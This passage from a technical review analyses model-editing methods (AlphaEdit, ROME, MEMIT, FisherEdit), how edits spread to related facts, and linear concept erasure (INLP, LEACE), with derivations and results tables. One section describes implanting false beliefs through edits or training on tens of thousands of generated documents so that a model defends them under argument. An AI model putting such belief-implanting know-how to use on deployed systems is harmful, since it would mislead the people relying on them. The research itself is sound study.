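where $F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to weight $(i,j)$, measured on 1,000 MMLU questions. A large $F_{ij}$ means that a small change to that weight has a large effect on the loss. The sum approximates how far the edit shifts the model's predictions, under the simplifying assumption that the effects of different weights don't interact. Unlike AlphaEdit's projector, it measures sensitivity.

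After about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, FisherEdit's average score across efficacy, generalization and specificity was higher than AlphaEdit's on all three main models.

| Model | AlphaEdit, default settings | AlphaEdit, best regularization | FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87.73 | 88.54 | 88.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.84 | 77.32 | 79.21 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 82.69 | 83.10 | 84.08 |

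FisherEdit's gain over a well-tuned AlphaEdit is small, and little of it may be in specificity. In a repeat of the Llama-3-8B test with three random orders of edits, average specificity was 73.91% for FisherEdit and 73.75% for AlphaEdit. The gap in generalization was larger, with 92.68% for FisherEdit and 90.17% for AlphaEdit. FisherEdit's preparation is also much faster, taking 18 minutes instead of nearly 11 hours.

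A further test supports the diagnosis better than the gain does. Setting every $F_{ij}$ to 1 leaves plain regularization, with no projector and no information about which weights are sensitive. Plain regularization averaged 87.71 on Llama-3-8B, almost the same as AlphaEdit's 87.73, though its specificity was about one point lower.

### Whether the two diagnoses conflict

Liu and colleagues blame leakage through the projector, while Yang and colleagues find that the projector has little effect. Both findings follow from the same cutoff. A projector that keeps nearly every direction lets edits disturb preserved keys in nearly every direction. The main limit on the disturbance is then the size of the weight change, which regularization controls. This explains why Yang and colleagues could remove the projector, but not the regularization, with little effect, and why Liu and colleagues found that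 models broke down as the total weight change grew.

The two groups disagree more about the remedy. Yang and colleagues abandon projection because a stricter version makes edits fail. Liu and colleagues extend it to protect earlier edits and find the extension essential on Llama-3-8B. However, Yang and colleagues made about 1,000 edits with a projector built only from the original keys, and Liu and colleagues tested their extended projector at 5,000 or more edits. Projection could be nearly useless at first and become important as edits accumulate.

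Liu and colleagues' test of the extended projector may also be confounded. They build the projector from $\lambda_1K_0K_0^\top$ plus the keys of earlier edits, where $\lambda_1$ is the weight of the restored penalty. With $\lambda_1 = 500$, one of the values they tried, an eigenvalue of 0.015 becomes 7.5, far above the cutoff. The formula as written therefore protects past edits but also protects the original keys more strictly, and their comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

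### How far side effects have fallen

In their survey of interpretability, Barez and colleagues judge that AlphaEdit and CrispEdit "have largely reduced side effects". AlphaEdit's original results support a smaller reduction than this wording suggests. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, specificity on Llama-3-8B fell from 89.48% to 67.88% with AlphaEdit and to 51.56% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit therefore avoided about 43% of MEMIT's loss on Llama-3-8B, and it avoided about 60% on GPT-J.

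Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these figures with the official code, measuring 68.96% specificity and 99.25% efficacy on Llama-3-8B. On ZsRE, which tests specificity with unrelated questions, the score did not fall. The remaining damage in these tests again fell mostly on subjects similar to the edited ones.

They also continued to 10,000 edits. Performance on general language tests held up through 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had found, but degraded after about 5,000, especially for Llama-3-8B. That model's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by the end, and its score on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

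Suresh and Hariharan's CounterFact results for long sequences are harder to trust. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 50% on all four models they tested, about what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. Yet on GPT-J, efficacy was back at 97.83% after 10,000 edits. They leave open whether efficacy really recovered or the evaluation was faulty. An evaluation error seems likely, since Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% on GPT-J at 5,000 edits by a stricter standard. The decline of Llama-3-8B is more credible because the language tests and Liu and colleagues' experiments both show it.

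AlphaEdit performed unevenly on newer models. On Qwen2.5-3B, efficacy reached 99.80% and specificity fell by only four points, but on Gemma-2-2B, efficacy was 45.25%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a step in Gemma-2 that rescales the MLP's output after the edited matrix. This step could make the edit miss its target, but it would not break the guarantee for preserved keys, because an unchanged output stays unchanged when rescaled. The unedited Phi-3 already preferred the false answer in 46.35% of cases, which suggests that AlphaEdit's apparent failure on that model reflects a problem with the test.

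Probability scores may miss some of the harm. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when efficacy, generalization and specificity matched the published values. Correcting the text-generation code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. They could not tell whether the cause was another software error or the editing itself.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested *CrispEdit* (2026), so their criticisms of AlphaEdit may not apply to it. CrispEdit uses a loss that measures the model's general capabilities. It estimates the curvature of that loss, meaning how quickly the loss rises as the weights move in each direction, and restricts edits to directions of low curvature, where the loss barely changes. This protects what affects the model's output, whereas AlphaEdit protects the directions in which keys are large. But CrispEdit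 also relies on a cutoff. The directions it allows can still have some curvature, so a large enough weight change can do damage, and the estimate covers only the capabilities that the loss measures.

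## Whether an edited fact carries over to its consequences

An edit can reach too little as well as too much. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Rome". For the model's answers to stay consistent, several others have to change too:

- Paraphrases and other names: a visitor looking for the Musée du Louvre should go to Rome.
- Logical consequences: the Louvre is in Italy, and Rome's museums include the Louvre.
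- Multi-step questions: the river that flows through the Louvre's city is the Tiber.
- Other languages: "Der Louvre befindet sich in" should continue with "Rom".

An edited fact doesn't always determine which related facts should change. If the Louvre is in Rome, the *Mona Lisa* may be there too, or it may have stayed in Paris. A fair test needs questions whose answers clearly follow from the edit.

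### Ripple-effect and multi-step tests

An edit's effects on related facts are often called ripple effects. Some papers, such as *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), use the term only for unwanted changes, but the benchmark RippleEdits also tests for wanted ones. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the benchmark's criteria using an edit to the musician Prince's sibling, and the same criteria apply easily to an edit about the Louvre. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The questions in this table are illustrations, not items from the benchmark.

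| What the test asks | Louvre example | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other names for the subject | Where is the Musée du Louvre? | 100% | 13.1% |
| Logical consequences | Which country is the Louvre in? | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| Two steps, subject named | Which river flows through the Louvre's city? | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Two steps, subject not named | Which city is home to the museum that owns the *Mona Lisa*? | 0% | 0% |
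| Other facts that should stay the same | Who designed the Louvre's glass pyramid? | 59.7% | 22.0% |

The zeros probably occur because these methods act on the key at the end of the subject's name, and a question about the owner of the *Mona Lisa* does not contain that name. Even if the model works out that the museum is the Louvre, it may do so after the edited layers, too late for the edit to act. When the question does name the Louvre, the edit inserts a value optimized to produce the word "Rome", which later layers may not be able to use to look up a river.

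*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured wanted and unwanted changes together. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but the model also lost 64.7% of the facts it should have kept. With AlphaEdit, both figures were higher, at 66.8% and 71.2%. The closer a fact's key was to the edited key, the more often the model lost that fact. Wanted changes were most common at moderate closeness, and very close keys could hinder them when the new answers differed. These are correlations, since the researchers did not vary closeness themselves. Their own method computes new values for the edited fact and its consequences together. It improved both measures by at least 7%, but it requires a list of the consequences in advance.

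The MQuAKE benchmarks test longer chains. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) used one of them, MQuAKE-CF, whose questions depend on one to four edited facts. They removed questions that the unedited model could not answer with the original facts, so a wrong answer is unlikely to reflect weak reasoning alone. After they used AlphaEdit to insert all the edits into Qwen3-32B as a batch, the model correctly answered 97.6% of the direct questions, 72.0% of the rephrased ones, and only 17.6% of the multi-step ones.

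Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its score to 35.5% on the direct questions and 14.2% on multi-step questions.

### Other languages

Verma and colleagues used AlphaEdit to change English facts in Llama-3.1-8B, then measured how often the new answer was more probable than the old one in each language. The new answer was more probable in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. The Hindi, Chinese and Urdu figures may overstate the transfer, because if the model had barely learned a fact in one of these languages, the new answer could be more probable about half the time without any edit.

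They also worked out what a ROME edit is missing. Let $r_1$ be the shift that the English edit makes to the layer's output on the English key. On the German key, the edit makes the shift $\alpha r_1$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction from the leakage equation. Let $r_2$ be the shift that an edit computed in German would have made, and split it into $\gamma r_1$ and a part $r_2^\perp$ at right angles to $r_1$. The squared error, relative to $\|r_1\|^2$, is then

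$$(\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}.$$

For German, the averages were $\alpha = 0.212$, $\gamma = 0.470$ and $\|r_2^\perp\|/\|r_1\| = 0.913$. Substituting these values gives about $0.07 + 0.83$, so over 90% of the error lies in directions that the English edit cannot supply. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact still left the ratio at 0.77 to 0.80 across the languages.

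The formula may also explain why training the model to represent translations similarly helped so little. After this training, $\alpha$ for German was 0.858 but $\gamma$ was only 0.486, so the edit overshot along $r_1$ and the first term doubled to about 0.14. For Hindi, the estimated total error rose from about 0.85 to about 1.03. These estimates are rough because they use averages, but they show that a larger leakage fraction does not always improve generalization.

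### One mask that reverses thousands of edits

Edits that carry over so poorly to their consequences may not have replaced the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by checking whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights.

They made 3,000 separate ROME edits from CounterFact, which gave them 3,000 edited copies of $W_2$. They then trained a single mask $K$, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the matrix, and multiplied every edited matrix by it entry by entry:

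$$\hat W \odot K.$$

A zero in the mask sets the corresponding weight to zero. The mask was trained to make the original answer more probable than the new one, remove no more than about 10% of the weights, and keep the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model. For MEMIT, 1,000 facts were inserted at once, and the mask was applied to only one of the edited layers.

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer is again more probable than the new one. The last column gives the share of unseen edits for which the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's.

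| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

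The training edits and the unseen edits covered the same ten relations, such as a person's native language. On ten other relations, the ROME mask still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2-3B. The mask also undid some of ROME's general damage to GPT-2 XL, lowering average perplexity from 44.5 to 25.7, compared with 17.8 before ROME was applied. In Llama-3.2-3B, where ROME had done little harm, the mask raised perplexity slightly, from 9.6 to 10.1.

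To see what the mask does, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally does to the original one. Attention in later layers also contributed much more than usual, while later MLPs contributed about as much as before. The mask removed most of this excess. Wang and colleagues had attributed specificity failures to excess attention, and Holmov and colleagues argue that excess attention also makes edits succeed.

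In a final experiment, they kept the mask active while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them, and that this is why edits fail to spread to related facts.

### Whether the old fact is still there

The evidence that the model keeps the old answers is strong. One fixed mask cannot contain the answers to 1,700 facts that were not used to train it, so those answers must come from the model.

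This does not show that the edited layer still holds them. ROME replaces that layer's old output for the Louvre's key, but other layers may still supply "Paris", as Hase and colleagues' results would suggest. Results from Holmov and colleagues also support this. When they set the largest 40% or so of the edited matrix's weights to zero, they also reversed about 90% of the edits in GPT-2 XL. If the old facts depended mainly on this matrix, zeroing that many weights would probably have damaged them too. An edit can therefore replace one layer's output but only suppress the old fact in the model as a whole.

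Every ROME edit in a given model uses the same matrix $C^{-1}$, so some of the overlap between edits may come from the editing formula. The mask's success on different facts therefore does not prove that the model has one mechanism through which all edits must work. Only 18% of the weights the mask removed were among those that ROME had changed most, so the mask does more than undo the largest changes.

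The drop to 38% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Holmov and colleagues conclude from it that the masked weights are necessary for editing, but more than a third of the edits worked without them. ROME computes its edit for the whole matrix and the mask then deletes part of that edit, so a method that took the mask into account might do better. Testing a random mask of the same size would help show whether the drop comes from losing these particular weights or from losing any 10% of the matrix's weights.

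An edit may leave a fact's consequences unchanged even if it replaces the old fact completely instead of suppressing it. A model may store "the Louvre is in France" separately from "the Louvre is in Paris", in which case replacing Paris would not change France. Suppression better explains why the old fact can return after an edit. AlphaEdit's score on direct questions fell by more than 60 points when the model reasoned first, perhaps because a longer answer gives the old fact more chances to return. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so attributing this drop to suppression is still a guess.

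### Related facts that share a structure

Models sometimes arrange related concepts in a shape that mirrors their relations. The months of the year, for example, form a ring in the activations of Llama-3.1-405B. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues studied what an edit does to such a shape. They trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three separate circular orders. Each fact specifies which entity lies one to four steps from another in a given direction, so changing one neighbour contradicts several other facts.

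The trained model arranged the entities in rings and could combine relations in ways it had not seen in training. The researchers used ROME to replace a correct neighbour with a false one, and measured accuracy on facts from another circular order, which ROME was supposed to preserve. Accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when the false neighbour was one step from the true one, by 66.7 points at two steps, and by about 75 points at three or four. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points.

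They measured the distortion of the ring as

$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F},$$

where $D_\varnothing$ and $D_*$ list the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit. Among the corrective edits, distortion and lost accuracy went together closely ($r^2 = 0.905$). Nishi and colleagues call this effect representation shattering.

A model this small has little room to absorb an edit, so language models may not show losses of the same size. Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern in a milder form. After 36 false edits to the order of the months, the further the false months were from the true ones, the more distorted the ring of months was and the lower the model scored on general reasoning. It is untested whether changing the Louvre's location to Lyon would do less harm than changing it to Rome.

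Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied which existing facts models get wrong after an edit. They linked 432,562 facts into a network through the people, places and things they share, then fine-tuned four models with 2 to 31 billion weights on false replacements for selected facts. Among nearby facts that a model had answered correctly before the edit, those with popular answers were the most likely to become wrong. An answer is popular if many facts in the network point to it, as they would to France. This pattern held in all four models. Name similarity explained little, since its correlation with errors was only 0.05.

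This seems to conflict with the finding that models have more trouble learning and retaining rare facts. Zhang and colleagues studied only facts the models already knew, which removes part of the conflict. A model may also get some of these facts right by guessing a common answer, and a small change could be enough to alter a guess. The results come from fine-tuning, so they may not hold for rank-one edits.

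Based on this finding, the researchers tried to reduce the damage by penalizing changes, during fine-tuning, to the model's predictions on a small set of facts with popular answers. With this penalty, Qwen3.5-9B still lost 68.0% of its correct answers, down from 79.8% without it. Protecting randomly chosen facts instead lowered the loss to 74.7%.

### An argument that perfect edits are impossible

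Under superposition, a ROME edit cannot leave every other fact untouched. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues more broadly that under superposition no edit can have both perfect generalization and perfect specificity. Guo assumes that a layer is a linear memory $W$ with $Ww_i = v_i$ for each of $n$ features. The keys $w_i$ have $d$ dimensions and are nearly orthogonal, with overlaps of at most $c/\sqrt d$. The ratio $\alpha = n/d$, which is unrelated to the leakage fraction above, is greater than 1.

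An edit $\Delta$ to feature $i$ must satisfy $\Delta w_i = v_i' - v_i$. Perfect specificity requires $\Delta w_j = 0$ for every other feature. With at least $d$ other keys, those keys will normally span the whole space, and a matrix that sends all of them to zero sends every vector to zero, including $w_i$. The two requirements therefore contradict each other. Guo also gives a lower limit for the average disturbance to the other features:

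$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\,\|v_i' - v_i\|\left(1 - \frac1\alpha\right).$$

The size of this limit is less well established than the contradiction. Guo calculates it by multiplying the disturbance from the simplest edit by the share of features that no correction can protect. This assumes that protecting some features leaves the disturbance to the rest just as large, which the proof does not show.

"Generalization" here requires only that the layer give exactly the right output for one key, which is closer to efficacy. The argument does not cover paraphrases, Italy or the Tiber, so it does not show that an edit must fail to carry over to its consequences.

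It also leaves plenty of room for approximate success. With Guo's values for Llama-2-7B ($c = 1.10$, $d = 4096$, $\alpha = 2.1$), the lower limit is

$$\frac{1.10}{64}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2.1}\right) \approx 0.009,$$

or less than 1% of the edit's size. Later layers could often ignore a disturbance that small, and the model's answer would stay the same.

Guo adds up such disturbances to get a limit of about 13 edits for Llama-2-7B, after which the model should be retrained. In tests with ROME, the model kept 90.8% of a set of trivia facts after 10 edits and 84.1% after 15, which is roughly consistent with that limit. But the limit is based on the assumption that the disturbances all push in the same direction. If they are independent, as assumed in the proof's variance calculation, their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of edits, and the same values give a limit of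 about 85 edits.

The choice of $d$ matters even more. The value 4,096 is the width of the residual stream, but the keys that ROME edits in this model have 11,008 dimensions. An $\alpha$ of 2.1 implies about 8,600 features, so there would be no contradiction with $d = 11{,}008$. The real number of features could be much larger, however, and then the contradiction would remain. Thirteen edits is not a limit for every method, since AlphaEdit kept much of its specificity through 2,000 edits.

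### Training on stories and documents

Another approach is to train the model on text in which the new fact is true. Gao and colleagues start with a short background story, which for the Louvre might explain when and why the museum moved. The model then writes multi-step questions that depend on the new fact and answers them with the story in its prompt. They train a copy of the model to give the same answers, mostly without the story.

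The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on MQuAKE-CF. The number before each arrow is for immediate answers, and the number after it is for answers with step-by-step reasoning. The unedited model answered 96.5% of the questions about nearby facts correctly.

| Method | Edited fact | Multi-step questions | Nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0% → 24.7% | 11.7% → 7.4% | 69.9% → 75.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% → 35.5% | 17.6% → 14.2% | 76.1% → 80.5% |
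| Fine-tuning on rephrased direct questions | 100% → 99.3% | 23.7% → 27.1% | 52.7% → 68.9% |
| Stories, trained on final answers | 98.6% → 72.3% | 89.0% → 43.6% | 83.3% → 91.9% |
| Stories, trained on reasoning and answers | not tested → 97.9% | not tested → 83.0% | not tested → 87.1% |

Training on stories improved both multi-step answers and specificity, so carrying an edit through to more of its consequences did not require more damage to nearby facts. The practice questions resemble the test questions, which could inflate the gain, but scores were almost as high on test questions reworded into unfamiliar forms.

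Whether an edit carries over depends a lot on how believable the new fact is. MQuAKE-CF contains edits such as making Swedish the official language of Japan. When a model trained only on final answers reasoned aloud, it sometimes recalled the new fact, labelled it fictional, and went back to the old one. On a second set of edits, which were realistic changes such as a new company head, ordinary fine-tuning scored 86.5% on multi-step questions and the story method scored 93.8%. AlphaEdit scored only 4.3%, so even plausible facts rarely carried over to their consequences when it inserted them.

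Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used far more text. To implant one false fact in Llama-3.3-70B, they trained it on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The generated documents all follow one detailed description of a world in which the fact is true. That description includes details such as what happened to the *Mona Lisa*.

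One of the implanted facts was that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the fact also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. AlphaEdit did poorly on such tests, even though the researchers split each description into many single-sentence edits. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the others.

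The trained model also defended most of the false facts when another model argued against them over four turns. Training on fewer documents per fact may not achieve this. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 200 to 500 documents per fact to train a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contained. The model accepted them more readily than a model without this training, but gave them up under pressure more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

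Document training also has limits. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found that unless the training data included ordinary web pages and each generated document began with a special tag, the model brought up the implanted fact too readily when answering unrelated questions.

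## What linear concept erasure leaves behind and what else it changes

Concept erasure should change every activation at a chosen layer, whereas a fact edit should change only a few answers. After erasure, the activations should reveal nothing about a concept such as gender but otherwise stay intact. Researchers use erasure for fairness, for example to stop a system that screens job applications from relying on gender. They also use it to study models. In amnesic probing, they erase a concept and treat any loss of performance as evidence that the model was using it. Both uses go wrong if the method leaves part of the concept behind or removes something else.

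### Removing one classifier's direction at a time

An early method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020). It starts by training a linear classifier to predict the concept. If the classifier's weight vector is $w$, its prediction depends on an activation only through $w^\top x$, so INLP makes that quantity zero for every input:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \frac{w^\top x}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

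A new classifier can often still detect the concept along another direction. INLP therefore trains another classifier on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

INLP can remove many dimensions from a model's representations. *LEACE* reports an amnesic probing test on the language model BERT, where the concept to erase was a word's part of speech, divided into 18 categories such as noun and verb. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a new classifier still did better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about the model, because INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE did so at layer 11. With hundreds of dimensions missing, it is hard to say whether INLP's damage at layer 6 had anything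 to do with parts of speech.

One reason for the damage is that a classifier trained on the concept also uses features that merely correlate with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the concept's own feature is enough for perfect predictions. Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for the concept and one for the model's task. Inputs with the concept lie at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and inputs without it at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. Classifying by the sign of the first coordinate is always correct, but it leaves the nearest points only 1 away from the boundary. A classifier trained to maximize this distance will instead use the direction $(1,1)$, which puts every point $\sqrt2$ away.

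Projecting out $(1,1)$ sends the first point of each class to $(0,0)$ and the others to $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$. Half of the inputs lose their task feature, and the concept is still readable in the other half. A second round would remove the only dimension left. In experiments on four data sets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the task features as the correlation between task and concept grew, until the task classifier performed no better than chance.

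Some researchers have read the number of INLP rounds needed to erase a concept as the number of dimensions a model uses for it. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is wrong. Let $S$ and $N$ be independent random numbers, and let the sign of $S$ determine the concept. If the activation is $(S, N)$, one round removes $S$ and erases the concept. The activation $(S+N,\,N)$ holds the same information. Here the best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so INLP projects out $(1,-1)$. This leaves the sum of the coordinates, $S+2N$, which still correlates with $S$. INLP then needs a second round, which also destroys $N$. The concept has one dimension in both cases. In simulations of this kind, INLP stopped after one round in all 20 runs with the first layout and took at least two in all 20 runs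 with each mixed layout.

In the example from Kumar and colleagues' setting, the class averages are $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, which differ only in the concept's coordinate. Mean Projection removes the difference between class averages, so it would leave the task feature unchanged here. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single such projection removed gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations. For a concept with several classes, Mean Projection needs one projection per class, as *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) explains.

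### The theorem behind LEACE

*LEACE* proves that every class has the same average activation if and only if no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy or squared error. Activations that meet this condition are called linearly guarded.

The first half of the proof assumes that every class has the average $\mu$. For a linear predictor $b + Wx$ and a convex loss $L$,

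$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+Wx,\,z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid z],\,z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(b+W\mu,\,z)\big].$$

The inequality holds because, within a class, the average loss is at least the loss at the average prediction (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always outputs $b+W\mu$, so some constant predictor does at least as well as any linear predictor.

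For the other half, suppose that a constant guess is the best possible under cross-entropy. With two classes labelled 0 and 1, and a share $\pi$ of inputs in class 1, the best constant guess is $\pi$. The slope of the loss as the weights move away from zero is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\pi - z)\,x] = \pi\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[x\mid z=1]\big).$$

If this slope were not zero, a small step against it would do better than the constant predictor. The class 1 average must therefore equal the overall average, which means the class 0 average does too.

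Equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the activation and the label. A linear map achieves this if it sends the covariance to zero, and many maps do. LEACE chooses the one that changes activations least on average. For a two-class concept, write $c$ for the covariance between activation and label, and $C$ for the covariance matrix of the activations. The result is

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - c\;\frac{c^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top C^{-1}c}.$$

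Every activation moves along the same line, by an amount that depends on how strongly a linear readout detects the concept in it. The formula for this amount has the same form as the one for the fraction of a ROME edit that reaches another key.

### What can still reveal the concept

Suppose the activations of one class are split equally between $-1$ and $1$, and those of the other between $-3$ and $3$. Both classes have an average of zero, so LEACE changes nothing. But their distances from zero differ, so a classifier that squares the activations can still separate them perfectly.

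Even a linear classifier can be right 75% of the time, by guessing the second class for values above 2 and the first class otherwise. The theorem still holds because it concerns convex losses, not accuracy. A convex loss penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, and the points at $-3$ lie far on the wrong side of the cut-off.

Real activations also keep a lot of information after LEACE. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased three concepts from the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. They then trained a small neural network to recover each concept and tested it on new examples. In a further step, they removed the two directions in which the spread of the two classes differed most. In the example above, this would delete the whole coordinate.

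| Concept | Always guessing the larger class | After LEACE | After LEACE and the spread step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a biography's subject | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety of a response | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |

For sycophancy, nearly everything that LEACE left behind was a difference in spread. For gender, most of it was something else.

More information probably remains than the networks detected. In one of the 13 models, Gemma-3-12B, the network trained to predict gender after LEACE was exactly as accurate as always guessing the larger class. After the spread step, accuracy rose to 60.6%. That step is a projection, which cannot add information, so the first network must have missed some.

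#### Stacking two classifiers

A concept can also reappear when one classifier uses the output of another. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. The concept is present in the upper right and lower left clusters and absent in the other two. The average of the points with the concept can then equal the average of the points without it, so the concept is linearly guarded. But a classifier with four classes can learn to predict the quadrant, and a second classifier can recover the concept from that prediction.

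Earlier work had assumed that the final layer of a language model could not recover an erased concept, because that layer is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the softmax function, which turns the layer's scores into probabilities, is not linear. They also proved that a downstream classifier with only two classes cannot recover the concept, but the proof requires that no linear cut-off can predict it. LEACE makes the averages equal, but the cut-off at 2 in the earlier example shows that this does not guarantee the proof's condition.

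#### New data

All of this assumes that the class averages are known, but in practice researchers estimate them from a sample, and the averages of other inputs will differ slightly. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) tested how much this difference matters for seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, in three language models. They fitted LEACE on 120 activations, trained a new linear probe on 40 others, and tested it on a further 40. Scores are averaged over the traits and models, and chance is 50%.

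| Edit | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|
| None | 89.3% |
| One random direction removed | 89.3% |
| LEACE | 66.3% |
| INLP, 20 directions removed | 66.9% |

LEACE removed more than half, but not all, of the probe's advantage over chance, even though the probe was linear. A small error in the estimated direction can cause this. Suppose the true difference between the averages of the two classes is $(3,0)$, but the sample gives $(3,1)$. Projecting out the estimated direction leaves a difference of $(0.3,-0.9)$, almost a third as long as the original. An activation has thousands of coordinates where such errors can occur, and 120 examples are few. The remaining difference should shrink with a larger sample. Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate any text after the erasure, so we can't tell from their test whether the models could still act on the traits.

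### Damage to correlated attributes

Erasing a concept also changes whatever correlates with it. Let a concept $z$ and another attribute $y$ each be $1$ or $-1$, equally often, with a correlation of 0.8, and let the activation be $(z, y)$. The covariance between activation and concept is $c = (1, 0.8)$. Since the first coordinate is the concept itself, the fraction in LEACE's formula equals $z$, and the activation becomes

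$$(z,\,y) - z\,(1,\,0.8) = (0,\; y - 0.8z).$$

| $z$ | $y$ | Share of inputs | $y - 0.8z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | −1.8 |

The attribute keeps only $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of its variance. For nine inputs in ten it shrinks to a fifth of its size, and for the tenth it nearly doubles. Its sign still matches that of $y$, so a new classifier could recover the attribute perfectly. But the later layers of a language model were trained on values of $1$ and $-1$, and they now receive different values.

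The concept also remains recoverable. The sign of the cleaned attribute agrees with $z$ for 90% of inputs, and its four possible values identify $z$ exactly. The attribute is linearly guarded only because the rare inputs at $\pm1.8$ balance the common ones in the average. If $y$ were a profession and $z$ a person's gender, the output of a perfectly accurate profession classifier would still match gender as often as profession itself does.

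Now apply the same map to inputs for which $z$ and $y$ are unrelated. The covariance between the cleaned attribute and the concept is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y - 0.8z,\; z) = 0 - 0.8 = -0.8.$$

Before the edit, $y$ carried no information about $z$ on these inputs. Afterwards, a linear probe can predict $z$ from $y$. Guessing $z=-1$ when the edited $y$ is above 1, and $z=1$ otherwise, is right 75% of the time. The map creates this dependence because it subtracts a correlation that these inputs don't have. As with Friedman and colleagues' simplifications, good results on the inputs used for fitting don't rule this out.

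Refitting LEACE on the unrelated inputs would produce a map that leaves $y$ unchanged, but that map would fail on the first set, where $y$ covaries with $z$. The only linear map that removes the covariance in both sets deletes both coordinates.

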